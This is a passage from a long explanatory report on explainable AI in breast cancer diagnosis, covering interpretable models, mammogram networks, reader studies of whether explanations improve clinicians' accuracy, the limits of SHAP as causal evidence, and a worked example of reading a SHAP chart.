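Another reply is that readable models need explaining too. *No silver bullet* argues that a reason read off a model by eye can contain many unnecessary conditions. Suppose a decision tree first tests whether texture is high, then tests worst area on both branches, and calls every sample above 900 malignant. Texture changes the result only for samples below 900. A sample with high texture and a worst area of 1,200 passes through both tests, so someone reading its path would report both as reasons, even though the area alone settles the diagnosis. Software can quickly remove the unnecessary conditions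 for a decision tree, so this argument supports adding such a tool to a readable model rather than choosing a black box.

### Why the weights of a linear model can mislead

A linear model's weights describe exactly how it calculates a score, but they are a much less certain guide to tumours. Adding one more model to the earlier example of radius $r$ and perimeter $p$, two almost identical measurements, shows the problem. All four models below give a score of 3.0 to a patient whose radius and perimeter are both 1.5 standard deviations above average.

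| Model | Score | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| $2r$ | 3.0 | 4 |
| $2p$ | 3.0 | 4 |
| $r+p$ | 3.0 | 2 |
| $5r-3p$ | 3.0 | 34 |

In the last model, perimeter has a negative weight, as if a longer outline protected against cancer. The score would indeed fall if perimeter grew while radius stayed the same, but real nuclei seldom differ in that way.

The data can barely distinguish these models. In ordinary linear regression with two features whose correlation is $\rho$, the variance of each weight is

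$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times what it would be if the features were unrelated. For a correlation of 0.99 the factor is about 50, so the typical error in each weight is about seven times as large. Another sample of patients could easily reverse a sign.

Both 2026 studies used a version of logistic regression that penalises the sum of squared weights. The last column shows that this penalty favours $r+p$, which makes the weights steadier and large opposing weights less likely. Because the even split comes from the penalty, it isn't evidence that radius and perimeter matter equally in tumours.

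The 1993 classifier avoids most of this problem because size, roughness and texture are different kinds of measurement. A doctor still shouldn't conclude from it that area matters and perimeter doesn't. Perimeter alone separates benign from malignant tumours slightly better than area alone, and a plane that used perimeter instead of area might have done almost as well.

### Additive models

Logistic regression assumes that each extra unit of a feature changes the log-odds by the same amount. An additive model drops that assumption by giving every feature its own curve:

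$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of cancer, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. Someone could score a patient by reading the height of each curve at the patient's value and adding up the heights.

An explainable boosting machine learns the curves from many tiny decision trees. Each tree uses a single feature and corrects a little of the remaining error, and the algorithm cycles through the features thousands of times. Adding up all the trees for one feature gives its curve. The model can also include a few pairs of features, each drawn as a coloured grid.

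Without such pairs, an explanation tool has nothing to add. Moving a feature changes every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so its partial dependence plot on that scale is simply $f_j$, shifted up or down. The interventional SHAP value is the height of the curve at the patient's value minus its average height over the background patients:

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{b\in E}f_j(b_j)$$

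WDBC is a poor dataset for testing whether the curves improve accuracy, because logistic regression already has an AUC of about 0.995 on it. The Coimbra blood tests would be more interesting, because the classifiers' scores there were highest in middle age, and a single weight for age cannot represent that pattern. An additive model would show the peak directly, which might lead a doctor to ask how the researchers recruited the healthy volunteers.

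Rudin reports that an additive model won a prize in a 2018 contest to predict credit default, where interpretable models performed as well as black boxes with explanations. This result is weak evidence about tumours, though the credit data, like tumour data, were a table of meaningful features. Correlated features remain a problem for additive models. Because radius and perimeter are closely correlated, adding a bump to the radius curve and subtracting it from the perimeter curve would barely change most predictions.

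### Mammogram networks that show part of their reasoning

The Wisconsin classifier also started from an image, but a person outlined the nuclei and software turned the outlines into named measurements before the simple formula was applied. A linear model on the raw pixels of a mammogram would be useless. An image of 2,944 by 1,920 pixels would need 5.7 million weights, and brightness at a given spot would raise or lower the predicted risk of cancer by the same amount in every woman, wherever her tumour was.

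Researchers have instead designed neural networks with a readable step inside, as in six of the 14 mammography studies reviewed by Pesapane and colleagues. GMIC, one of the systems in the Finnish comparison described earlier, is an example. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images*, modelled it on how a radiologist works:

1. A small network scans the whole mammogram and draws two coarse maps, one for benign and one for malignant findings.
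2. The software picks the six square patches where the maps are strongest.
3. A larger network examines those patches in detail and gives each a weight for how relevant it is.
4. A final step combines the evidence from the patches with the small network's view of the whole breast.

GMIC was trained on a New York screening collection using only the diagnosis for each breast, without outlines of the lesions. The table gives the AUC for detecting malignant findings in the test set.

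| System | AUC | Training used lesion outlines |
|---|---|---|
| DMV-CNN with heatmaps | 0.886 | Yes |
| ResNet-34, better of two versions | 0.889 | No |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.908 | Yes |
| GMIC, single model | 0.913 | No |
| GMIC, five models averaged | 0.930 | No |

In a fair comparison between single models, GMIC did better than ResNet-34, a standard black-box network. Its small lead over Faster R-CNN is within the variation between training runs. GMIC was also about four times as fast as ResNet-34. The readable step therefore did not reduce accuracy on these images.

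The radiologist can see which patches the larger network examined, but not what it responded to there, because that network is still a black box. The small network's view of the whole breast also reaches the final score without passing through the maps. The version of GMIC that located cancers best had an average Dice coefficient of only 0.325, and its AUC was lower, at 0.886. The system also had weak results on the Finnish images, so its readable design did not make it transfer well to other hospitals.

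AsymMirai predicts a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next one to five years. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, built it as a simpler version of Mirai, an established black-box network. They kept the first part of Mirai, which extracts features from the images, and replaced the rest with a comparison of the two breasts, according to ecancer's *Researchers develop deep learning model to predict breast cancer*. *Mammo-FM* (2025), which rebuilds the design on a newer network, sets out the calculation. The software compares the features at each location in one breast with those at the matching location in the other, and a linear formula turns each difference into an asymmetry score. The highest score in each view counts, and the risk score is the average over the two standard views, from the side (MLO) and from above (CC):

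$$R=\tfrac12\left(\max A_{\text{MLO}}+\max A_{\text{CC}}\right)$$

A radiologist can therefore find the exact spot in each view that determined the score. But the differences are between features that a deep network learned, so the spot doesn't show what kind of difference it was. The design can also miss the increased cancer risk from high density in both breasts, because density that matches on the two sides produces little asymmetry.

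Donnelly and colleagues report that AsymMirai approximated Mirai's predictive power, and conclude that differences between the breasts were key to how Mirai makes its predictions. The second claim is harder to establish because one model can match another's predictions while using different features, as Rudin, a co-author, warned in 2018. It is plausible that Mirai also relies on asymmetry, since AsymMirai reuses the first part of Mirai, but similar accuracy alone doesn't prove it. In *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026), a newer network had a higher AUC than pretrained versions of both models for all five prediction periods in two datasets.

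Prototype networks classify an image by comparing it with past cases. During training, the network selects small parts of images as typical examples of each class. It then measures how closely parts of a new image resemble each example, and the score is a weighted sum of these similarities. For a mammogram, the explanation might show a mass beside a spiculated mass from an earlier patient with cancer. Rudin illustrates prototype networks with photographs of birds and describes the networks as about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from.

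Pesapane and colleagues' review includes prototype networks for mammography, which compare a new mass with a stored example. A radiologist can judge whether the two masses look alike, a check that a heatmap does not allow. But the network measures similarity with its own learned features, so it may have matched the masses for their contrast or graininess when the radiologist sees that both have spiky edges.

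## Do explanations help clinicians diagnose better?

Advice from an AI system often makes clinicians more accurate, but explaining the advice has seldom improved their accuracy further. In the most detailed breast cancer experiment, clinicians did worse when the system also showed them where the tumour was. Some experiments in radiology and dermatology found gains, mostly from explanations in words or in terms that doctors already use. Researchers have rarely tested whether SHAP or LIME improves a diagnosis, and apparently never for breast cancer.

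### Twenty-eight clinicians and an ultrasound classifier

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, recruited 28 US-based breast cancer clinicians, of whom 17 were radiologists, five were oncologists and six had other roles, such as surgeon. They had nine years of experience on average, and about 65% had already used AI to help diagnose breast cancer.

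The clinicians worked online, classifying breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI assisting them was a neural network with an accuracy of 81%, trained on a public collection of 780 images. Each clinician completed five rounds of ten images, first alone and then with more and more information from the AI. The accuracy and trust figures below come from the researchers' statistical model.

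| What the clinician saw | Accuracy | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | Lower than with any advice | Not applicable |
| Plain advice: the AI's diagnosis | 73.6% | 3.03 |
| Diagnosis and the probability of each class | 74.1% | 2.98 |
| The same, plus the tumour's location | 66.3% | 3.09 |
| The same, plus high- and low-confidence areas | 66.8% | 2.89 |

Every kind of advice gave significantly better results than reading alone. Probabilities made almost no difference. Showing the location lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points compared with plain advice, and showing it with confidence levels lowered accuracy by 6.8 points. Both drops were statistically significant, but the differences in trust were not.

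Clinicians also found the most detailed version harder to understand than plain advice, agreed with it slightly less and took about 55% longer over each image. Rezaeian and colleagues concluded that plain advice was the best of the four designs.

### Why accuracy may have fallen

An outline around a suspected tumour could make a wrong diagnosis look more convincing, or draw attention away from the rest of the image. But the drop may have been unrelated to the explanations.

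Each round had ten images, so one image is worth ten points and a drop of 7.3 points is less than one image per clinician. If the rounds used different images, one harder case or one extra AI mistake in the location round could have produced most of the drop. The paper does not report how often the AI was right in each round. Its statistical model accounted for differences between clinicians but not between images, so the significant result doesn't rule out either explanation.

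On average, clinicians agreed with the AI about as much when it gave the location as when it gave plain advice, but their accuracy was lower with the location. Either they accepted more of the AI's mistakes or the AI was wrong more often in that round. The AI's accuracy in each round would help to show which.

All the clinicians also saw the five versions in the same order. By the time the location appeared, they had already read 30 images, so fatigue may have lowered their accuracy, or practice may have raised it. A random order would have spread these effects across all the versions.

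The gain over reading alone is also uncertain because the study recorded diagnoses differently once clinicians had AI advice. In the first round, clinicians chose their own diagnosis. In later rounds, they rated how far they agreed with the AI, and the researchers counted any rating above neutral as the AI's diagnosis. Only clinicians who disagreed entered their own. A clinician who found the AI's answer plausible but would have chosen another was therefore counted as agreeing, which could have raised or lowered the measured accuracy depending on whether the AI was right. The researchers scored all four kinds of advice this way, so the scoring doesn't explain the difference between them.

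The experiment also provides little evidence about SHAP or LIME. A probability indicates the classifier's confidence, and an outline marks where the system found a tumour, but neither shows which features pushed the score towards cancer.

### Do high confidence scores cause over-reliance?

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) reanalysed what appears to be the same experiment by the AI's confidence level. They classed advice as high-confidence if the leading diagnosis had a probability of at least 90%, and compared the results with those for plain advice, which came without a score.

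When the score was low, clinicians trusted the advice less, agreed with it less and took longer, which is a sensible response to uncertain advice. The paper concludes that high scores were harmful because they raised trust and led clinicians to accept advice too readily. However, the increases in trust and agreement were small and not statistically significant.

The accuracy figures probably contain an error. The reported drop of 8.7 points with low scores was far from significant (p = 0.675), while the reported drop of only 1.5 points with high scores was significant (p = 0.020). Both can be correct only if the estimate for high scores is about 30 times as precise as the one for low scores. The two estimates are almost equally precise for trust, agreement and reading time.

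The table probably has either two accuracy drops or two p-values swapped. If the drops are swapped, high scores went with an 8.7-point loss of accuracy, which would support the paper's conclusion. If the p-values are swapped, that loss came when the AI was unsure. The other estimates in the table fit swapped drops slightly better, but the researchers would have to check their data to be certain.

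Even with a corrected table, the comparison would mix the effect of the confidence score with whatever caused the earlier drop in accuracy. Clinicians saw confidence scores in every round after plain advice, including the two rounds with the tumour's location, where accuracy was lower anyway. Showing over-reliance would require evidence that clinicians followed wrong advice more often when the score was high, but the paper doesn't separate right advice from wrong.

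The same analysis found that stress rose significantly when the location first appeared, while mental effort did not change. *Clinician perspectives on trust and adoption of AI in breast cancer diagnosis* (Rezaeian, Ghorbanichemazkati and colleagues, 2026) added interviews with 11 of the clinicians and concluded that their trust depended more on the system's reliability in practice than on transparency alone. Like the original paper, it found that adding explanations did not significantly raise trust. All three papers seem to draw on the same 28 people, so they amount to one piece of evidence.

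### What happens when doctors see SHAP or LIME

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which people evaluated explanations of medical images. Only four concerned breast imaging. One applied LIME and Grad-CAM to a breast cancer classifier, but the review records no measurement of doctors' trust or accuracy for that study. Another, with only four readers, reported that explanations improved radiologists' classification of BI-RADS 4 lesions.

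There seem to be no reader studies of real explanation methods on mammograms. The nearest substitute is a 2023 experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. The researchers made the explanations by hand instead of generating them from a classifier. According to Ud Din and colleagues, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions.

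Outside breast cancer, the review reports no improvement in accuracy when ten radiologists used several attribution methods, including SHAP, to look for prostate lesions on MRI scans. In a larger experiment, 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual images, which show what would change the diagnosis, produced better understanding and more trust than LIME. The participants were not medical experts, so the result may not apply to doctors.

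Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, used SHAP on patient records, the kind of data it is best known for. Ten doctors in Pavia, Italy, each judged ten past COVID-19 cases. A classifier had predicted either hospital admission or care at home for each case, and the doctors saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and an explanation from a second, readable model. The researchers chose the cases so that half the predictions were wrong, and told the doctors that some would be.

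The doctors still agreed with 86% of the predictions on average. Even if they accepted all 50 correct ones, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. SHAP was their favourite explanation, mainly because it was simple.

These numbers can't show that SHAP caused the agreement, because no doctor saw the predictions without explanations. The doctors also saw the correct cases first, which may have built up their trust before the errors appeared. A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, so a doctor who agreed with a "wrong" prediction might sometimes have made the better decision.

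Most other tests of SHAP with doctors measured their opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report on heart rhythms increased their trust in the prediction. The paper describes this as formative feedback, not clinical validation. Trust is useful only if doctors trust correct predictions more than incorrect ones, which a general approval rating doesn't measure.

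Doctors may also like a chart without fully understanding it. Heart specialists in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* praised SHAP's bars and colours, but some found the axis and units unclear at first, and one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, which dealt with ALS, a nerve disease, clinicians also needed a spoken explanation to understand SHAP values well enough.

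The format of an explanation can matter more than the method that produces it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler attribution method, among medical students and the general public. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. When the study accounted for format, the only clear advantage was for a written version of Occlusion-1 over a SHAP chart, which suggests that participants mostly preferred text.

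One of the heart specialists liked SHAP because its top feature was the one the specialist would have guessed. A classifier can rely on a sensible feature and still be wrong about the patient, even if such a match is reassuring. Lee and Freitas (2022) found that explanations had negative effects on a significant group of healthcare professionals. They linked these effects to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing belief.

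### Compared with no AI, or with AI alone?

The totals in Ud Din and colleagues' review look much more favourable. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Of the 34 studies that measured decisions or diagnostic accuracy, 23 found an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

However, the review accepted either AI without an explanation or no AI at all as the baseline for decisions. A study that compares explained advice with no advice measures the combined benefit of the advice and the explanation. If the advice is good, such a study can find an improvement even when the explanation is useless.

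In an experiment on brain tumours, 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. Most of the improvement, 5.2 of the six points, came with the prediction, and the 0.8 points that followed the heatmap were not statistically significant. The review cites the full rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among its positive results. When the heatmap prompted a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

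The total of 23 out of 34 therefore doesn't measure how often explanations themselves improved decisions. Measuring that would require counting only studies that compared the same advice with and without explanations.

The quality of the studies is also a concern, because 33 of the 51 had ten or fewer clinicians and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. The results of those eight are less encouraging than the totals. They include the neurosurgeons' experiment and the one by Rezaeian and colleagues. In a third, a trial in a working emergency department, 45 doctors received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays but did not change their diagnoses. In another, 27 eye specialists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's output.

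Explanations were least effective at protecting against the AI's mistakes. Only six studies tested this directly, and the two that found a benefit had both changed how doctors received advice. One presented arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases instead of a heatmap. Similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9% in a study with 16 clinicians.

Doctors may not look more closely at an explanation when they most need to. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while they received treatment advice. According to Ud Din and colleagues' summary, the doctors paid no more attention to the explanation when the advice was unsafe.

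### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Some of the most favourable results come from large language models, which can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. All of them diagnosed the same 20 cases from short descriptions and CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI, and the other three each received a different kind of advice from GPT-4, which is now an old model.

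| Advice | Accuracy of the AI alone | Radiologists' gain over no advice | How often they followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, with reasons | 65% for the top choice | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists given this reasoning also scored 7.2 points higher than those given the short answer. Both groups had AI advice, so this comparison comes much closer to isolating the effect of an explanation, although the short answers sometimes included a brief reason.

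Part of the difference may come from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its own accuracy by five percentage points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did significantly better than the short answer. But it had no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. They point out that this stricter check removed the cases where advice made the most difference.

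They believe seeing the reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors. The last column of the table supports this when the full reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not when it is compared with the short answer. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with either the short answer or the full reasoning. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained errors, 94% still followed it. This suggests they often judged the diagnosis without checking each step of the reasoning.

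A written argument also differs from a SHAP chart as a kind of explanation. SHAP values come from running the classifier on altered inputs, whereas a language model writes text that may not reflect how it reached its answer, as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment shows that such text can help radiologists, which it could do even if it misdescribed the model.

### Skin cancer: experts and beginners

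Dermatologists have benefited from explanations in their own vocabulary. The system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) looks for the visible signs that dermatologists use, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It names the signs and marks them on the image. These signs are similar to the BI-RADS descriptors in Karimzadeh and colleagues' ultrasound system. The explanations are based on 14 dermatologists' annotations of 3,611 images.

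In that study, 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions first without AI, then with the system's predictions, and finally with both predictions and explanations. Dermatologists had more confidence in their diagnoses and more trust in the system with explanations than with predictions alone. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found that 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, and the gain had no clear link to their experience. Many of the studies in the review lacked this comparison. If the explanations always came last, as in the earlier study, practice could account for some of the gain in accuracy.

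Other explanations of skin images have not helped doctors in the same way. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. Participants saw a prediction with a confidence score, either alone or with similar images, a heatmap or an explanation written by a language model. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

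According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), doctors were most accurate when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. They also resisted wrong advice better than the public did. Every kind of explanation made the public more accurate, but largely because people deferred to the AI, so the gain depended on the AI being right. Written explanations made people more confident even when the AI was wrong, and they often found vague reasons more convincing.

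Lead author Orson Xu says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The reported results support the warning about beginners more clearly than the claim about experts. Expertise may also not be the only reason for the difference between the groups, because the public judged whether a mole was cancerous, while the doctors listed possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions.

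Participants also relied more on the AI when they saw an explanation before making their own assessment. The researchers suggest that clinicians should enter a first diagnosis before the software shows any AI output. In Rezaeian and colleagues' breast cancer experiment, the AI's answer appeared with the image, so clinicians could not commit to a diagnosis before seeing it.

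## What may a clinician conclude from a flagged feature?

If the explanation is accurate, a clinician may conclude that the classifier relied on the flagged feature. The clinician would need other evidence to conclude that the diagnosis is right, that the feature would be as useful at another hospital or that it helps to cause cancer. SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots are better suited to finding faults in a classifier, although they can miss some.

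### Four claims that papers run together

Papers on breast cancer classifiers often draw conclusions about tumours directly from a SHAP ranking. This inference combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | The case of worst area in WDBC |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation describes the classifier correctly | Changing the feature and running the classifier again, or repeating the explanation | Good for nuclear size as a group, poor for the exact rank of area |
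| The classifier reflects a real pattern in its data | Good results on held-out cases, no leakage, and the same pattern in a simple comparison of the groups | Strong, since area alone has an AUC of 0.970 |
| The pattern holds in other patients | Tests at other hospitals, with other equipment | Weak, since all the samples came from one hospital |
| The feature plays a part in the disease | Experiments, or studies designed to establish a cause | None from these explanations |

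The review *Beyond Post hoc Explanations* reports that LIME and SHAP achieve only 30–40% fidelity to what models do with medical images. Such figures can be hard to interpret because they depend on how researchers define fidelity, and because SHAP is not designed to copy the classifier.

The most serious gap for WDBC is the lack of evidence from other hospitals. Bamodu and colleagues call validation on samples from elsewhere the most critical step before any clinical use. They are looking for partner laboratories in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia.

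A doctor can use a flagged feature in a diagnosis without knowing whether it causes cancer. Large nuclei can help to reveal cancer without causing it, just as a fever helps to reveal an infection. Causes matter for preventing or treating the disease.

### Why a SHAP value is not a causal effect

A SHAP value compares a classifier's scores for different inputs, and a change in the score may differ from what would happen to a patient whose body changed. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, demonstrated this difference using simulated patients for whom they had set the true causes.

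They trained XGBoost on 20,000 simulated hospital patients to predict kidney disease from four features. On 100,000 new simulated patients, the model had an AUC of 0.80 and its probabilities were accurate. Its SHAP plot would still have misled anyone looking for causes:

- An insulin prescription had the strongest effect on the score, although insulin did not cause kidney disease in the simulation. Diabetes caused both, and the model had no record of diabetes.
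- Smoking had the weakest effect, although it was a cause. It acted through high blood pressure, which was already among the model's features.
- Older age lowered the score, although age raised the risk of disease. The data covered only people in hospital, where older patients may have been admitted for many other reasons.

SHAP described the model's behaviour correctly in all three cases. But a doctor who treated the plot as medical advice might stop a patient's insulin, which would probably do harm. Carriero and colleagues add that interpretable models have the same limitation, because their weights also describe patterns in the data.

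If a feature such as age pushes a classifier's score in an unexpected direction, the model is not necessarily faulty. The pattern may be real among the patients who supplied the data but absent from the general population.

### When a partial dependence plot can show a cause

Under strict conditions, a partial dependence plot can estimate a causal effect. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that its formula matches the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment:

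$$E[Y\mid do(X=u)]=\sum_c E[Y\mid X=u,\,C=c]\;P(C=c)$$

$Y$ is the outcome, $X$ is the feature in the plot and $C$ stands for the other features. The term $do(X=u)$ means that someone sets the feature to $u$, which differs from merely finding patients who already have that value. A classifier's score estimates the expectation inside the sum, and the plot averages that score over the other features. The result has a causal meaning if three conditions hold:

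- The classifier's scores are close to the true probabilities.
- None of the other features is a consequence of the feature in the plot.
- The other features block every "back-door path", meaning every route by which a common cause could link the feature to the disease.

The plot cannot confirm the last two conditions. Checking them requires medical knowledge, usually set out as a diagram of what causes what. Even then, Zhao and Hastie recommend treating the plot as a source of hypotheses to test in an experiment or a carefully designed study.

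In WDBC, the classifier uses the effects of cancer on nuclei to predict the cancer itself. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how long they studied. The estimate may be good, but adding a few points to a grade does not change how long the student studied. Likewise, a lower value for nuclear area would lower the classifier's score without making the tumour benign.

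Patient records contain better candidates for causes, such as hormone replacement therapy (HRT), but the conditions are still hard to meet. HRT can increase breast density, and the Saudi hospital records described earlier include both features. In an invented example, a model estimates a woman's risk at 1.0% without HRT, 1.2% with HRT at the same density, and 1.5% with HRT and the higher density it causes. A partial dependence plot for HRT leaves density unchanged, so it shows an increase of 0.2 percentage points instead of the full 0.5.

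*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) calls the smaller figure a natural direct effect and proves that partial dependence plots show such effects on a model's output. It also defines a plot of the total effect, in which the other features respond to the change. This plot requires a causal model of how the features influence one another.

### A worked case: a needle sample scored 0.95

The patient, classifier and numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory measures a needle sample the same way the WDBC samples were measured. A gradient-boosted classifier trained on WDBC scores it 0.95 for malignancy. The SHAP chart has a base value of −0.50 and the following bars.

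| Feature | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Worst area | +1.70 |
| Worst concave points | +1.50 |
| Worst perimeter | +0.60 |
| Worst radius | −0.20 |
| Worst texture | −0.45 |
| All other features | +0.29 |

The clinician should start by checking which class and unit the chart uses. The bars add up to 3.44, and adding the base value gives 2.94. That cannot be a probability, but it works as log-odds:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.94}}\approx0.95$$

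The chart therefore explains the malignant class on the log-odds scale. In a chart for the benign class, every sign would be reversed and the total would convert to a probability of 0.05.

The base value converts to a probability of 0.38, close to the share of cancers in WDBC. The bars therefore show why this sample scored higher than a typical mix of Wisconsin samples. Explaining why it scored higher or lower than other suspicious samples would require a different background set.

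Texture pushed the score down slightly. Without its bar, the total would be 3.39, or a probability of 0.97. The bar is more than a quarter as long as the one for worst area, but it lowers the probability by only about two percentage points at this end of the scale.

Worst area, perimeter and radius all measure nuclear size, so the clinician should add their bars together, which gives +2.10. The negative bar for radius only offsets part of the positive contribution that SHAP assigned to the other two, so it is not a reassuring sign about the patient. The chart then attributes the high score mainly to large nuclei and dented outlines.

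### Does 0.95 mean a 95% chance of cancer?

A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of cancer only if the classifier is calibrated, that is, if about 95 of every 100 samples with that score turn out to be malignant. SHAP cannot test this because it explains the score without comparing it with actual diagnoses. A classifier with an excellent AUC can still be poorly calibrated, since AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

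Bamodu and colleagues compared predicted probabilities with actual diagnoses for their WDBC classifiers. Logistic regression was the best calibrated. XGBoost was somewhat overconfident in the middle of its range, and the random forest's probabilities deviated in an S-shaped pattern. With only 114 test samples, few can have scored near any given value, so the calibration curves give only a rough idea of how far to trust a score of 0.95.

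Calibration also depends on how common cancer is among the patients. In WDBC, the odds of cancer are 212 to 357. Suppose the invented patient attends a clinic where only 10% of sampled lumps are malignant. If benign and malignant nuclei look the same there as in Wisconsin, the score's odds of 19 to 1 need the following correction:

$$19\times\frac{0.10/0.90}{212/357}\approx3.6$$

Odds of 3.6 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 78%. The sample still needs urgent attention, but the chance that it is benign has risen from one in 20 to more than one in five, even though the SHAP chart would be identical in both clinics.

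### Were there similar patients, and does a second check agree?

A classifier returns a score even for a sample unlike anything in its training data. The clinician, or more realistically the laboratory, should check how many training samples had similar size, outline and texture, and what their diagnoses were. A score of 0.95 is an extrapolation if only two or three training samples were similar.

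A dataset can also lack whole categories. Bamodu and colleagues note that WDBC divides samples into benign and malignant, whereas real needle samples also include indeterminate and atypical ones, which are the hardest to diagnose. A classifier trained on WDBC has to classify those samples as benign or malignant.

In an experiment on skin tumours, reported in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) left dead tissue out of a network's training data. The network then mistook large areas of dead tissue for cancer. A version trained with examples of dead tissue did not make this mistake.

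The laboratory should also test the explanation by retraining the classifier on slightly different samples and comparing the SHAP values. Rerunning TreeExplainer on the same classifier with the same settings gives the same values, so it doesn't test their stability. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near the decision boundary. A score of 0.95 is well away from the usual cut-off of 0.5, but the order of the size features could still change.

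A clinician can compare the SHAP explanation with one from LIME, though the two methods measure slightly different things. A simpler check is to lower all three size measurements together to typical benign values and run the classifier again. If the score falls sharply, it depended on size. If it stays high, the dented outlines may be enough for a malignant score without large nuclei. The SHAP chart could be correct in either case, but a score that stays high would rule out an error in measuring size as its cause.

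Clinicians may not worry much about disagreement between explanation methods. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them alerts about patients at risk of deteriorating, with conflicting explanations from two methods. The participants did not see the disagreement as a major concern, provided the alert was accurate. But Rahman and colleagues had chosen cases in which the alert was correct. When a real alert appears, nobody knows yet whether it is correct, so disagreement may be a useful reason to look more closely.

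### If the explanation looks wrong

If the pathologist sees small, even nuclei on the invented patient's slide, but the chart gives large nuclei as the main reason for suspicion, the measurements should be checked first. The software may have drawn one outline around two overlapping nuclei. Worst area is the average of only the three largest values, so a single bad outline can raise it a great deal. If the outline is wrong, the laboratory should correct it and run the classifier again.

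If the measurements are right, someone may have misread the chart, for example by mistaking the benign class for the malignant one. An odd direction may also reflect a real pattern among the patients in the training data, as in the kidney example.

If the conflict remains, the clinician should not use the score to settle the diagnosis. The triple test of needle sample, examination and imaging still applies, and a biopsy can resolve the doubt. An odd explanation is not evidence that the lump is benign, because a classifier can reach the right answer for a poor reason, and the explanation may be wrong. The clinician should also report the case to whoever maintains the classifier, since the same problem may affect other patients' results.

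### If the explanation looks right

The chart for the invented patient looks convincing because pathologists expect large nuclei with dented outlines in cancer, but some benign samples also have large nuclei. An AUC of 0.970 for worst area means that in about 3% of pairs of one malignant and one benign sample, the benign sample has the higher value. If the classifier wrongly called such a benign sample malignant, SHAP would probably flag nuclear size, and the bars would add up just as they do for a correct diagnosis.

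Explanation methods can produce intuitively reassuring results even for untrained models, according to a study cited in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026), the published version of the defence described earlier. The review *Augmentation or erosion* warns that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping clinicians tell correct output from incorrect.

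The match makes some faults in the data less likely, but the probability of cancer has to come from the classifier's record on similar patients and from the other tests.

### Auditing a classifier or justifying a diagnosis

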